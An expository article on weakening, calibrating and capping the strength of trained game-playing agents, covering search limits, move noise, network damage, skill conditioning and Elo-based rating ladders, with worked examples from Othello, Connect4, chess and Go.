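# Lowering and setting the strength of a trained AI agent

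## What can be adjusted in a trained agent, and why anyone would weaken it

A trained agent, such as a program that plays board games or a language model that uses software tools, chooses actions using what it learned in training. An agent's strength is how well it performs against stated opponents or on stated tasks under stated conditions. Whoever runs the agent can still change its strength after training by shortening its search, randomising its choices, damaging its network, or entering a skill rating for it to imitate, if the model accepts one.

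Othello shows why someone would want to weaken an agent, because programs overtook the best human players long ago. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Murakami (2000), in *Othello*, described losing all six games of a match in August 1997, when he was world champion, to Logistello, a program by the computer scientist Michael Buro. He lost one game by 55 discs to 9. Murakami was reading 10 to 15 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), which he put at about the human limit. Logistello checked every line to 14 plies and promising ones to 22, and with 24 squares still empty it could calculate the rest of the game perfectly within six minutes. Programs have improved since then. *Othello is Solved* (2023) established by computer that perfect play from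 the opening position leads to a draw, and a program described in *IEEE Transactions on Games* in 2026 beats Edax 4.6, one of the strongest open-source Othello programs.

Such a program can't give an average player an even game, with about as many wins as losses over a series, by playing perfectly or by playing to lose. Perfect play leads to a draw only if both sides play perfectly. For *Egaroucen* (2021), nyanyan.dev altered his contest-winning Othello program so that it tries to reduce its own discs, and he bills it as the weakest in the world. A similar program became a hit in Japan in 2019, and people enjoyed beating it. Edogawa's *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it* reported about 4,000 wins and 1.29 million losses for that program, a win rate of roughly 0.3%. Its programmer trained it to finish with few discs, rather than weakening an already trained agent.

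### Weakening, calibrating and capping

Making an agent weaker can mean three things. Weakening, in the narrow sense, means reducing the agent's strength by any amount. Calibrating means setting the agent to a specified strength, so leaving it too weak is as much a failure as leaving it too strong. Capping means ensuring that the agent never exceeds a limit, whoever uses it.

Weakening, calibrating and capping an agent differ most in the evidence they require. A match between the altered agent and the original is enough to show weakening. Calibration needs a scale, a measurement on that scale and some idea of the error. A well-calibrated control can still be useless as a cap. A cap fails only when the agent plays above the limit, but an average score can't rule that out. An agent that scores 50% against club players may still play particular positions at full strength, and a user who wants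 more strength may restore the old setting or allow more thinking time.

The Othello case is a calibration problem made harder because the opponent's strength is unknown and takes several games to estimate. In Go, *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) reached 80% accuracy in estimating players' strength from 10 games and 92% from 20, which is impressive but not much help in a newcomer's first game.

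### Who needs a weaker agent

The most common reason to weaken an agent is to give people a training partner. Fujita (2021), in *AlphaDDA*, argued that players get frustrated when an opponent is much stronger than they are, lack a challenge when it is much weaker, and leave in both cases. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, extended the argument to teaching and professional training, where a hopelessly strong opponent discourages learners and a feeble one teaches them nothing. This is plausible, but neither work tests it on people. Fujita tested agents only against other programs, and Cohen-Solal and Cazenave write that a rigorous study with human players is beyond their current means.

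An agent also needs more than an even score to be a good partner. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) object in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* that most methods tune the win rate to about 50% and ignore how people at that level play. An agent could reach 50% by mixing excellent moves with absurd ones, and a learner would gain little from studying either.

Researchers also weaken agents to get opponents of graded strength. To measure how good their own Othello agent was, Norelli and Panconesi (2021), in *OLIVAW*, ran the program Edax at search depths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 plies. In a tournament where each entrant could earn at most 70 points, these four versions earned 4, 13, 36.5 and 54.5. Weakened versions used this way need to differ reliably from one another and be reproducible by other researchers, but it hardly matters whether they play like humans.

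Developers can also use weaker agents in place of weaker users to test a product without recruiting hundreds of people. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) includes prompts for a language model to act as a player of the strategy game StarCraft II with a given skill level and describe how that player regards an AI opponent. Writing "novice" in a prompt does not by itself produce novice play, so a simulation like this needs a separate check of the agent's strength if the skill level is supposed to matter.

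Finally, a developer may want to cap a risky ability, for example by keeping a language model useful for ordinary programming while limiting how well it can break into computer systems. This is the only one of these purposes in which the user may be trying to get around the control.

### How an AlphaZero-type agent chooses a move

Much of the research on adjusting strength uses agents modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which is a single number estimating the outcome on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

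The network by itself is not the strong player. Norelli and Panconesi, whose agent follows the same design, call their bare network "a rather weak player"; with a search of 1,000 simulations per move, the same network took a game off a former world champion in a best-of-three match. The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores likely continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation has three steps:

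1. Selection: start at the current position and follow moves down the tree of positions examined so far, taking the highest-scoring move at each point, until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Expansion and evaluation: run the network on that position, store its policy for the moves available there, and read off its value.
3. Backup: carry that value back along the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on it and updating each move's average value.

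The score in the selection step comes from a rule called PUCT, short for polynomial upper confidence tree, which *Chess AI* (2021) traces to work by Rosin in 2011 and its later use at DeepMind. In position s, the search follows the move a with the largest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after move a, from the point of view of the player to move. P(s,a) is the probability that the policy gives the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N(s) is the total over all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much weight goes to exploring. A move scores well if it has produced good results, or if the policy rates it highly and the search has rarely tried it. The second part of the score shrinks as visits to the move accumulate, so the policy matters most early in the search and the results of the simulations matter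 most later.

In the original AlphaZero, c grows slowly with the number of visits. With the values in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), it starts at 2.5 and reaches about 2.54 after 800 visits. Fujita keeps it fixed at 1.25.

An invented example with c = 1.25 shows the rule at work. After 16 simulations, a position with three legal moves looks like this:

| Move | Policy P | Visits N | Average value Q | PUCT score |
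|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The policy favoured A, so A received most of the early visits, but B has turned out better. The next simulation goes to B, and the nine after that will too if the averages stay where they are, giving B 13 visits to A's 12. The agent normally plays the most visited move when the simulations run out, so it plays A if it stops after 16 simulations and B if it stops after 26.

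A conventional chess engine, such as the 2016 version of Stockfish, follows possible continuations to a limited depth and scores the positions it reaches. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best option, and skips branches that cannot affect the answer. It has no policy and counts no visits, so its search budget is a depth or a number of positions. In the comparison by Silver and colleagues, Stockfish searched about 70 million chess positions a second, versus 80,000 for AlphaZero.

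### Where each control acts

A control is any quantity that someone can change after training to lower or tune an agent's strength, and its value is called the setting. A control can be added at several points in the decision procedure above.

The most obvious setting to adjust is the amount of search. Running fewer simulations leaves the network unchanged but gives the search less chance to correct the network's initial estimates, as with moves A and B. This control has a floor, because an agent with almost no search still has the skill of the network alone.

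Move noise acts after the agent has run its full search. The agent draws its move at random, with odds that depend on the visit counts. Commonly, each move's probability is proportional to its visit count raised to a power z, the strength index. *Learning to Stop* (2020) writes the exponent as 1/τ and calls τ the temperature; as τ falls towards zero, the agent goes back to playing the most visited move every time. (Stockfish's built-in strength settings also act on the final choice.) Chen and colleagues point out that such methods leave the search tree identical at every strength. This is harmless in a training partner but a serious weakness in a cap on strength, because anyone who can see the visit counts can find the full-strength move.

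Parameter damage means disabling or disturbing part of the trained network, which makes both the policy and the value less accurate. One version of AlphaDDA does this by switching off randomly chosen units. How much strength the agent loses should depend on the search. Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas the chess engine's method carries the largest errors up to the final decision. If they are right, a long search will offset some of the damage, so the damage setting has to be chosen for a specific search budget.

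Skill conditioning gives the model a rating along with the position, and the model predicts what a player of that rating would do. A user can then change the setting by entering a different number. This works only if the developer trained the model on games by players of known rating, so the rating input can't simply be added to an ordinary AlphaZero. Chen and colleagues use a method that falls between this and the search controls. They train a network on human games of known rank to score how strong a move is, then put that score inside the PUCT rule so that the search favours moves of the target rank.

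Another option is to change what the search is looking for, which does not fit any of these places. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave keep a strong evaluation function but replace the goal of winning with the goal of winning by as little as possible. Their agent picks the least favourable of the moves that look favourable, or the least bad move if none does. They tested this in seven board games, including chess, against much weaker evaluation functions. With 20 seconds per move, an ordinary search won 95% of the games, while the modified search won 21%, drew 54% and lost 24%, which is close to even. A version that aimed for a result as near to zero as possible, on either side, lost 69% of its games, so the exact goal matters a great deal. The agent loses none of its ability, since it needs an accurate evaluation to steer towards a narrow result. That can suit a training partner, but it would be a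 poor cap, because the agent would return to full strength if someone restored the old goal.

### Elo ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Calibrating and capping both need a number for strength, and in games the usual one is the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

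For equal ratings, d = 0 and E = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Fujita rated an AlphaZero-type Othello agent at 1970 and a player that picks legal moves at random at 954, so a control would have to lower the agent's rating by about 1,000 points to make games between them even.

Silver and colleagues print the formula with base e instead of base 10 but keep the constant 1/400. As printed, it gives 0.73 for a 400-point lead. The standard form, which Fujita also uses, has base 10.

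The same curve comes out of an older statistical model of paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, which Chen and colleagues use to train their strength estimator, gives each player i a positive number λᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

Setting λ = 10^(R/400) in the Bradley–Terry formula, where R is a player's Elo rating, and dividing the numerator and denominator by λᵢ gives exactly the Elo formula. A player with a 400-point lead therefore has a λ ten times the opponent's. Chen and colleagues write λ as e^β and call β the strength score, so one unit of β corresponds to about 174 Elo points. This form of the Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, while Elo's expected score also counts a draw as half a point.

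The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player in a pool would not change any prediction. A program rated 1600 among other programs therefore can't be compared with a person rated 1600 on a chess site until someone plays games that connect the two pools.

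## Measuring strength against a fixed ladder of opponents

A ladder is a set of opponents of different strengths, called rungs, that an agent plays so that it can be placed on a rating scale. The tester holds the rungs' ratings fixed while changing the agent's settings. In an ordinary rating system, the winner takes points from the loser, so tests of a badly weakened agent would raise the rungs' ratings. A 1500 measured at the end of the week would then represent a different strength from a 1500 measured at the start.

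Getting from a set of opponents to a confirmed setting takes eight steps:

1. Choose rungs that differ in strength and in the way they play.
2. Play a round robin, in which every rung meets every other, and calculate the rungs' ratings from the results.
3. Freeze those ratings.
4. Fix one setting of the control and play the agent against every rung, taking each side in half the games.
5. Find the single rating for the agent that best fits all its results.
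6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at other settings and plot rating against setting.
7. Read off the setting that corresponds to the target rating.
8. Play new games at that setting against opponents that had no part in the fit.

### A five-rung ladder for Connect4

In Connect4, two players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first to line up four wins. Fujita built a ladder of five programs for the game. The strongest is AlphaZero with its full 200 simulations per move. The next two are MCTS players without a neural network, one running 300 simulations per move and the other 100. They evaluate a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. The fourth is a minimax program that looks three plies ahead and scores the resulting positions by hand-written rules. The last picks legal moves at random.

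The mixture of methods is useful because rungs that were all shortened versions of the same AlphaZero would share the agent's weaknesses, and the rating would then poorly predict how well the agent plays against other opponents.

All five players began with a rating of 1500. After 50 round-robin tournaments, AlphaZero was rated 1978, the two MCTS players 1731 and 1506, minimax 1355 and the random player 930.6. Fujita then fixed these ratings and had each weakened version of AlphaZero play 50 games against every player on the ladder, moving first in half of them. The gaps between ratings apply only to Connect4. The two MCTS players are 225 points apart in that game but only 84 apart in Othello, so each game needs its own round robin.

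The lowest rating, the random player's 930.6, may be unreliable. Fujita updated ratings after each batch of games, with a step size of 8 points per game. If the random player lost every game, this method would keep lowering its rating until the tournament ended, because no finite rating fits a player who never scores. We can safely conclude little more from the rating than that the random player is far weaker than minimax.

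With the rungs frozen, the agent's rating r is the only unknown. The Bradley–Terry model fits best at the value of r where the agent's expected total equals the total it actually scored:

Σ Sⱼ = Σ Nⱼ Eⱼ(r)

Sⱼ is the number of points the agent took from rung j, Nⱼ the number of games they played, and Eⱼ(r) the agent's expected score per game, which the Elo formula gives from r and the rung's frozen rating. Suppose a weakened agent takes 121 points from 250 games on the Connect4 ladder (the result is invented, but the rungs are Fujita's). Trying r = 1500 gives this:

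| Rung | Rating | Expected points from 50 games | Share of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1978 | 3.0 | 8% |
| MCTS, 300 simulations | 1731 | 10.5 | 23% |
| MCTS, 100 simulations | 1506 | 24.6 | 35% |
| Minimax | 1355 | 34.9 | 29% |
| Random | 930.6 | 48.2 | 5% |

The expected points add up to 121, so the agent's rating is 1500. If the total had been lower, the tester would have tried a higher r. The last column shows how much each match helps determine the rating, and these amounts vary widely.

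### How many games a rating needs

Fifty games near an even score measure a rating to within about ±96 Elo points at 95% confidence, if games can't end in a draw. Each game between equal opponents then scores 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 50 games has a standard error of 0.5/√50, or 0.071. Near an even score, one Elo point changes the expected score by (ln 10/400) × 0.25, or 0.00144. Dividing 0.071 by 0.00144 gives a standard error of 49 Elo points, which is multiplied by 1.96 for the 95% interval. An agent that scores 50% in this test could have a true expected score of 63%.

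For scores away from 50%, the standard error of a rating from N games with average score s is

SE = 400 / (ln 10 · √(N · s(1 − s)))

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) uses this version to rate chess engines that coding agents wrote in 17 programming languages. The term s(1 − s) measures the information in one game. It peaks at 0.25 for an even score and shrinks towards zero as the match becomes one-sided.

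Combining matches against several rungs gives a more precise rating than any one of those matches alone. For the invented agent at 1500, the five matches together give a margin of ±57. Playing all 250 games against one equal opponent would have narrowed it to ±43, but the rating would then depend entirely on that opponent. Fujita's ladder is also less precise towards its ends, where an agent at 1140 or 1978 would get about ±69 from the same number of games.

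Games against an opponent 1,000 points below the agent add almost nothing to the estimate of the agent's strength. The agent should score 99.7% against that opponent, so the most likely result of 50 games is 50 wins. The chance of 50 wins is 85% if the gap is 1,000 points, but it is also 61% at 800 points and 95% at 1,200. One such game gives about an eightieth as much information as an even game, so matching 50 even games would take roughly 4,000. On Fujita's ladder, the random player is 1,047 points below full-strength AlphaZero, so games against it help measure the agent's strength only once the agent has become very weak.

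*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess network that plays without search, shows the effect. Badanin rated other models by having each play 1,000 games against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. Otter, a model of about that strength, was rated 2021, with an interval from 2002 to 2041. A language model called C1 drew 12 games and won none. It was rated 1112, with an interval from 968 to 1190, more than five times as wide as Otter's.

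Lopsided matches aren't always wasted, though. One coding agent in Acher and Jézéquel's study tested its engine against four levels of Stockfish, with 300 games at each, and scored 80%, 45%, 19% and 7.5%. Acher and Jézéquel say the 80% and 7.5% matches carry almost no information. Their formula supports this only for the 7.5% match, where each game gave 28% as much information as a game in the 45% match. The 80% match was as informative as the 19% match, which they count as useful.

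If an agent loses every game in a match, the result gives only an upper limit on its rating, and testers can easily set that limit too low. Acher and Jézéquel treat nine straight losses to a program rated 1820 as a sign that an engine is no stronger than about 1438. But a player rated about 1660, who would score 28% per game against that program, would still lose nine in a row one time in twenty. One of their Ruby engines lost every game against the reference programs and received an upper limit of 1349. When they added the games that the engines had played against each other, its rating was 1753.

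Badanin's rules of thumb for the width of an interval can be set beside the formula for an even match without draws:

| Games | Formula, even score | Badanin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±96 | – |
| 100 | ±68 | ±70 |
| 200 | ±48 | ±50 |
| 1,000 | ±22 | ±30 |
| 2,000 | ±15 | ±21 |

The larger figures in the last column are somewhat cautious, since some of his own models and opponents have intervals of about ±20 at 1,000 games. But one repeated test suggests the caution is sensible. The same saved network was rated 1817 in one batch of 1,000 games and 1776 in another. The difference between two measurements has an interval √2 times as wide as either one, or ±42 here, so chance alone could just about explain the 41-point gap.

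Halving the width of a rating's confidence interval takes four times as many games. An interval of ±50 points takes about 185 games between evenly matched opponents, ±25 takes about 740, and ±10 takes more than 4,600. For a training partner, ±50 is probably enough, because a 50-point error changes the expected scores in an even match to only 57% and 43%.

### Why ready-made rungs need measuring

Stockfish seems to provide a ready-made ladder of opponents. Its Skill Level runs from 0 to 20, and a separate option, UCI_Elo, accepts a target rating. Both weaken the engine by making it sometimes choose an inferior move. A tester could use the published rating of each level instead of running the round robin.

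The published ratings don't carry over reliably. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reproduces estimates from Stockfish's official repository, which put Skill Level 5 at about 2204 and level 0 at 1320. Acher and Jézéquel, using their own laptop, measured level 5 at 1658 ± 126 and level 0 at 900. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since Acher and Jézéquel tied theirs to two other chess programs. The rest could come from the version of Stockfish, the computer, the thinking time or the memory allowance, all of which Frisoni and colleagues list as affecting the numbers. Whatever the cause, an agent calibrated to 1700 would be slightly stronger than level 5 on Acher and Jézéquel's scale but far weaker on the repository's.

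Frisoni and colleagues tested chess models against Stockfish levels 0 to 5. They limited Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move but still used the official ratings for those levels. Their comparisons between models are valid because every model faced the same opponents. However, any error in the official ratings under that limit carries over to the models' ratings, which the researchers advise interpreting only within their own tournament.

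UCI_Elo has a different fault. Its steps are too small. Acher and Jézéquel found that raising the setting from 2400 to 2600 added about 100 points of playing strength on their machine, and raising it from 1800 to 2200 added about 300. The 2400 setting played at roughly 2050 and the 2600 setting at roughly 2150. An engine that scores evenly against "Stockfish 2400" could therefore be advertised as 350 points stronger than it is.

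This happened to most of the coding agents in the study, which had estimated their engines' ratings themselves. The worst case was an assembly-language engine with a claimed rating of 2481 and a measured rating of 1403. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, nine came out within 150 points of the first claim. But for the seven engines that had used UCI_Elo and also had a proper measurement for comparison, the repeated results were on average 348 points too high. A test can give consistent but wrong results if the opponents on the ladder have been assigned the wrong ratings.

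The labels may not even be in the right order. One C engine scored 35% against the 2000 setting and 70% against the 2200 setting. Acher and Jézéquel call this direct evidence that the labels don't form a calibrated ladder and say more games would not help. But more games might well have removed the reversal, which is about 2.4 standard errors with only 20 games per setting and is one of the most striking results among 46 matches.

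Direct matches between settings give firmer evidence. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, set Stockfish 15.1 to three levels: 2500, 2000 and 1350, the lowest that version allows. The 2500 setting scored 93.8% against the 2000 setting, a gap of about 470 points. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest. The 2500 setting should therefore have won nearly every game against the lowest too, but it scored 93.9% over 400 games and lost 18 of them. That score corresponds to a gap of about 474 points, compared with the 1,150 points between their nominal ratings.

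No set of three ratings can fit these results, because the 2500 setting was clearly stronger than the 2000 setting but did worse against the same weak opponent. Flick and colleagues found that the 18 losses were long games, and suggest that longer games give random errors more chances to matter. They gave the engine only 10 milliseconds per move, so the labels may be more accurate when it has more time. A tester who wants to use these settings as rungs has to check this by playing them against one another (step 2 of the procedure).

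### Anchors, hardware and match conditions

A round robin determines only the differences between ratings, so tying a ladder to another scale requires an anchor, which is an opponent whose rating on that scale is already known. Fujita's ladder has no anchor, and its ratings average 1500 only because every player started at 1500. An agent rated 1500 on it is evenly matched with the weaker MCTS player, but that rating doesn't show which human players the agent would suit.

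Acher and Jézéquel used two chess programs as anchors, Rustic (rated 1820) and Asymptote (rated 2150). These ratings come from a published list that ranks engines by their games with each other, so neither anchor connects the scale to human players. One anchor is enough to set the overall level of the scale. A second anchor with a different rating also checks the spacing, so it would expose compression like that of UCI_Elo.

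Errors in the anchors' ratings carry over into every rating calculated from them. In their final fit to 3,256 games, Acher and Jézéquel put the best engine at 2094 ± 56. The fit held the ratings of the Stockfish levels fixed, although they had measured three of them only to within 112 to 126 points. The ±56 therefore includes chance variation in the game results but not the uncertainty in the Stockfish ratings. An error in the anchors matters less when comparing two settings of one agent, because it shifts both ratings in roughly the same direction.

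When a rung has a time limit, its strength depends on the hardware, because a faster computer examines more positions in the same time. Flick and colleagues first ran their games on a shared server, again at 10 milliseconds per move, and later repeated them on a laptop. At the lowest setting, draws rose from 1.1% to 18.8% of games, and White's wins fell from 51% to 43%. They had also rewritten the program that ran the games, so the computer may not be the only reason. For their last two studies they gave the engine a fixed 3,000 positions per move, so the amount of search was the same on any machine. A ladder that other people are meant to reproduce should also limit positions instead of time.

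The time control, meaning how long each side may think, can also favour one type of player. According to Acher and Jézéquel, the same engine can appear about 300 points stronger at 0.2 seconds per move against the UCI_Elo 2400 setting than at two minutes per game, plus one second per move, against Skill Level 10. That comparison changes the opponent as well as the clock, but it shows how much an unchanged agent's rating can vary.

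The rule for handling illegal moves also affects measured strength. Frisoni and colleagues tested models that write out their moves as text and sometimes produce illegal ones. When an illegal move forfeited the game, their five best models of individual grandmasters averaged 64.1% against Stockfish level 0. When the software restricted them to legal moves, they averaged 77.1%, a difference of about 110 Elo points. Frisoni and colleagues also surveyed 13 earlier papers on chess language models. Only five estimated a rating, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, opponents and number of games.

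### Repeated games, the first move and draws

The error formulas assume that games are independent. If two programs always choose the same move in the same position, a 50-game match between them contains at most two different games, one for each assignment of colours. The usual remedy is to start from a variety of opening positions. Badanin's models always play their most likely move, so he takes openings from a prepared list and has the players play each one twice, swapping colours. Acher and Jézéquel drew their openings from a set of 256 positions. When both players always repeat their moves, adding games from the same few openings narrows the calculated interval without adding information.

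A small set of openings can also bias the result. Flick and colleagues played 2,030 games of Connect4 with the same weak program on both sides, forcing the first disc into each column equally often. The first player won 63% of the games that began in the centre column and about 41% of the rest. If draws are ignored, the first move alone made a difference of roughly 160 Elo points.

Switching sides removes the first player's advantage from the average, but the average can hide a large difference between the two sides. One version of AlphaDDA, which changes its number of simulations during the game, beat Fujita's minimax player in 69% of their Connect4 games. It won 94% when it moved first and 44% when it moved second. A person as strong as the minimax player would rarely beat it when moving second but would have a nearly even game when moving first.

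Draws affect both the rating and its error. Fujita's update formula, as printed, adds 8 points for each win above expectation and counts a draw as zero wins, so two equal players who drew would lose 4 points each. The five Connect4 ratings add up to almost exactly 7,500, the total they started with, so either the round robin contained hardly any draws or the program counted each draw as half a win. The difference would matter in later tests, where AlphaDDA and full-strength AlphaZero drew 96 of their 100 Connect4 games. Under the printed formula, both ratings would fall steadily over those games.

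Counting only wins can also suggest a decline when there is little or no real one. In Flick and colleagues' first set of chess games, White won 51.0% of games at the lowest setting and 42.4% at the highest. White's estimated score, which counts a draw as half a point, fell only from 53.4% to 51.8%.

Draws make the error smaller, since a draw is closer to the average result than a win or a loss. If half the games in an even match are draws, the error after 50 games is ±68 instead of ±96. The formula with s(1 − s) doesn't account for draws, so it overestimates the error when some games are drawn.

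### From a rating curve to a setting

To hit a target rating, the tester needs to measure ratings at several settings, some below the target and some above, and fit a smooth curve through the points. The horizontal axis should use a scale that makes the curve close to straight. For the number of simulations, this is usually a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same space. The strength index described in a later section can be plotted unchanged.

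Suppose an agent rates 1400 with 10 simulations per move and 1600 with 40. That is 200 points for two doublings, or 100 per doubling, and a target of 1500 falls at 20 simulations. In general, if the fitted line is

R = a + b · log₂ n

with n the number of simulations, then the setting for a target rating R* is

n = 2^((R* − a)/b)

The error in the setting equals the error in the rating divided by the slope. With an error of ±57 points in the rating and a slope of 100 points per doubling of simulations, the setting is uncertain by 0.57 doublings either way, a range of 13 to 30 simulations. If the slope were 25 points per doubling, the range would be 4 to 97.

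A curve of rating against a setting can be used to choose the setting for a target rating only where the curve is steep. Fujita found that changing the exploration constant c in the PUCT rule made no significant difference to the rating except at zero, so that curve can't be used to choose c, however many games are played. The same problem arises with the number of search simulations once adding more no longer raises the rating.

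Fitting one line to many settings also reduces the number of games needed. If seven settings each have an error of ±57 and a straight line describes them, the error in the middle of the line falls to about ±22. This reduces only the error from luck in the agent's games. A rung with the wrong rating shifts all seven points in the same direction, and the line will fit the wrong values just as well.

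A curve that should only rise can still dip because of noise. If the dip is within the margin of error, it is reasonable to force the fit to rise steadily. If the dip is well outside it, it is worth checking the results against each opponent separately, since the agent may be getting better against some and worse against others.

### Confirming the setting on new opponents

The setting that comes closest to the target in the first round of tests probably does so partly by luck. Badanin describes the same problem in choosing the best of about 70 trained models. Part of the winner's lead was likely due to chance, and its first test was among those that overstated its strength. Playing new games at the chosen setting corrects for this and takes few games compared with measuring the whole curve.

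A rating also depends on who the opponents were, and playing new games against the old rungs doesn't fix this. One of Badanin's models rates 1890 when judged only by its games with Stockfish, below Otter at 2021. Yet it beat Otter, scoring 56.1% over 1,000 games. When Badanin fitted ratings to all 64,746 games between 20 players at once, the model rose to 2006 and Otter fell to 1972. The model's rating shifted by 116 points, several times the stated error of either rating. These error bars account for chance in the game results but not for the choice of opponents, which is the main argument for using a varied ladder and for testing on players outside it.

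Fujita kept three opponents out of the search for AlphaDDA's settings. Two were MCTS players with 200 and 50 simulations. They were similar to opponents he had used in the search, and AlphaDDA's results against them were in line with its results against those opponents. In Connect4, the version that varies its number of simulations won 22%, 32%, 46% and 58% of its games against MCTS players with 300, 200, 100 and 50 simulations, respectively.

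The third, a minimax player with different scoring rules, was a harder test. In Othello on a 6-by-6 board, the same version of AlphaDDA won 65% of its games against the minimax player used in tuning and 96% against the new one. The tuning may have fit the first player too closely, or the new player may be weaker than AlphaDDA can play. Fujita's ladder has no rating for the new player, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Rating the reserved opponents in the original round robin, while leaving them out of the agent's tuning, would avoid this ambiguity.

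Sometimes a tester has only one good reference player. Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026) had this problem with the two-player card game Gin Rummy in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*. Their trained agents beat a random player more than 99% of the time and tied with copies of themselves, so win rates against these opponents couldn't separate a good agent from a mediocre one. They wrote a fixed, rule-based expert and never trained agents against it. They then graded every agent by its win rate against the expert, with each side playing both seats equally. The expert won between 70% and 99% of these matches.

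Kelidari and colleagues used 2,000 games for their main agents and 400 to 600 for each entry in broad comparisons, which they say is enough to rank general approaches but not to separate entries of similar strength. Their improvements raised the best agent from about 30% to about 34% against the expert. That gain is detectable with 2,000 games, where each figure has an error of about 2 percentage points, but would not be with 400, where the error is about 4.5 points.

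Apart from grading, Kelidari and colleagues used the expert only to choose which saved version of each agent to keep. They acknowledge that this makes the final figures optimistic, even though they measured the chosen version again over 2,000 games. The second measurement removes the luck of the first, but not the bias toward versions that happen to do well against this particular expert. Measuring that bias would require a different opponent.

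## Limiting how much the agent searches

The simplest way to weaken an agent that searches is to stop its search early. An operator can set the search budget in four units:

- simulations, the passes that MCTS makes through its tree (also called rollouts, playouts or visits)
- positions examined, which chess programmers call nodes
- depth, the number of plies that the search looks ahead
- time, per move or per game

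A time limit is the only search limit whose effect depends on the hardware, and this also applies to ladder opponents that play under a time limit. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) gives an idea of the size of the effect. With 10 seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish running on eight processor threads scored 86.8% against the same program on one thread, a gap of 327 Elo points. A tester who has to use a time limit can at least record how much search it allows. Stockfish 17.1 includes a command that measures a computer's speed in positions per second.

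Fixing the number of simulations removes this dependence, but two searches with the same count can still differ in quality. To keep a graphics processor busy, a program may start several simulations before earlier ones have returned their results, so it chooses each path with less information. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, found that running 16 simulations at once lowered his chess agent's rating by about 45 Elo points at 1,000 simulations per move and by about 235 at 100. Many programs also keep the part of the tree below the move just played, so a search limited to 100 visits may begin with some of them already done. A reproducible setting therefore has to specify how many simulations run at once and whether the program reuses the tree.

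The same search limit also produces different playing strengths in different programs. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni (2021) rated two chess engines at fixed numbers of positions per move. Lc0, which follows AlphaZero's design, was rated above 2200 with a single position. Stockfish 13 needed about 5,000 positions to reach that level, according to values Braun read off Meloni's curve.

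Depth is the crudest unit, because each extra ply multiplies the work and no setting falls between one ply and two. Very shallow searches can also expose quirks in the program. In the forum thread *testing the random mover agianst small depths*, Michal Witanowski explained that his engine Caissa played badly at depth 1 because it discarded some candidate moves before examining them. He expected a fix to add about 200 Elo points under those test conditions, with no real effect on ordinary play.

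### One network at different simulation counts

Before building AlphaDDA, Fujita varied only the number of simulations used by the trained AlphaZero network for each of three games, and rated each version on his fixed ladder. In Connect4, the rating rose quickly from 5 to 20 simulations and did not change significantly from 40 onwards. In Othello, on both the 6-by-6 board and the full one, the rating levelled off at about 200 simulations.

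Most of the useful adjustment in Connect4 therefore happens within two doublings of the number of simulations. On a difficulty slider running evenly from 1 to 200 simulations, the top 80% would have almost no effect on the agent's strength.

Extra search may still add strength where the curve looks flat. The strongest player on the ladder was AlphaZero itself at 200 simulations, and ratings near the top have an error of roughly ±69 points, so a 50-point gain between 40 and 200 simulations could easily have gone unnoticed. This hardly matters for creating a weaker opponent, but it would matter to someone relying on the search limit to cap the agent's strength.

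Even with one simulation, AlphaZero was stronger than the random player in all three games. This is the weakest that limiting search can make it, since a single simulation can't compare moves and the choice depends almost entirely on the network.

Fujita found that the exploration constant c makes no significant difference except at zero. The constant changes how the search divides its simulations among the moves, but the agent plays the move that gets the most simulations, and a good move usually gets the most under any sensible division. At zero, the policy no longer affects the division. Changing c therefore works roughly like an on/off switch and doesn't give a range of strengths. The constant does matter during training, because the network learns from the searches that c shapes. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared three values during training and got clearly the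 strongest Go player from 1.5.

### What a doubling of search is worth

In Go, more search keeps improving play up to much larger budgets. Tian and colleagues played the final network of ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, against itself, with one side running twice as many simulations as the other. Across budgets from 800 to 25,600 simulations, they measured a gain of about 200 Elo points per doubling.

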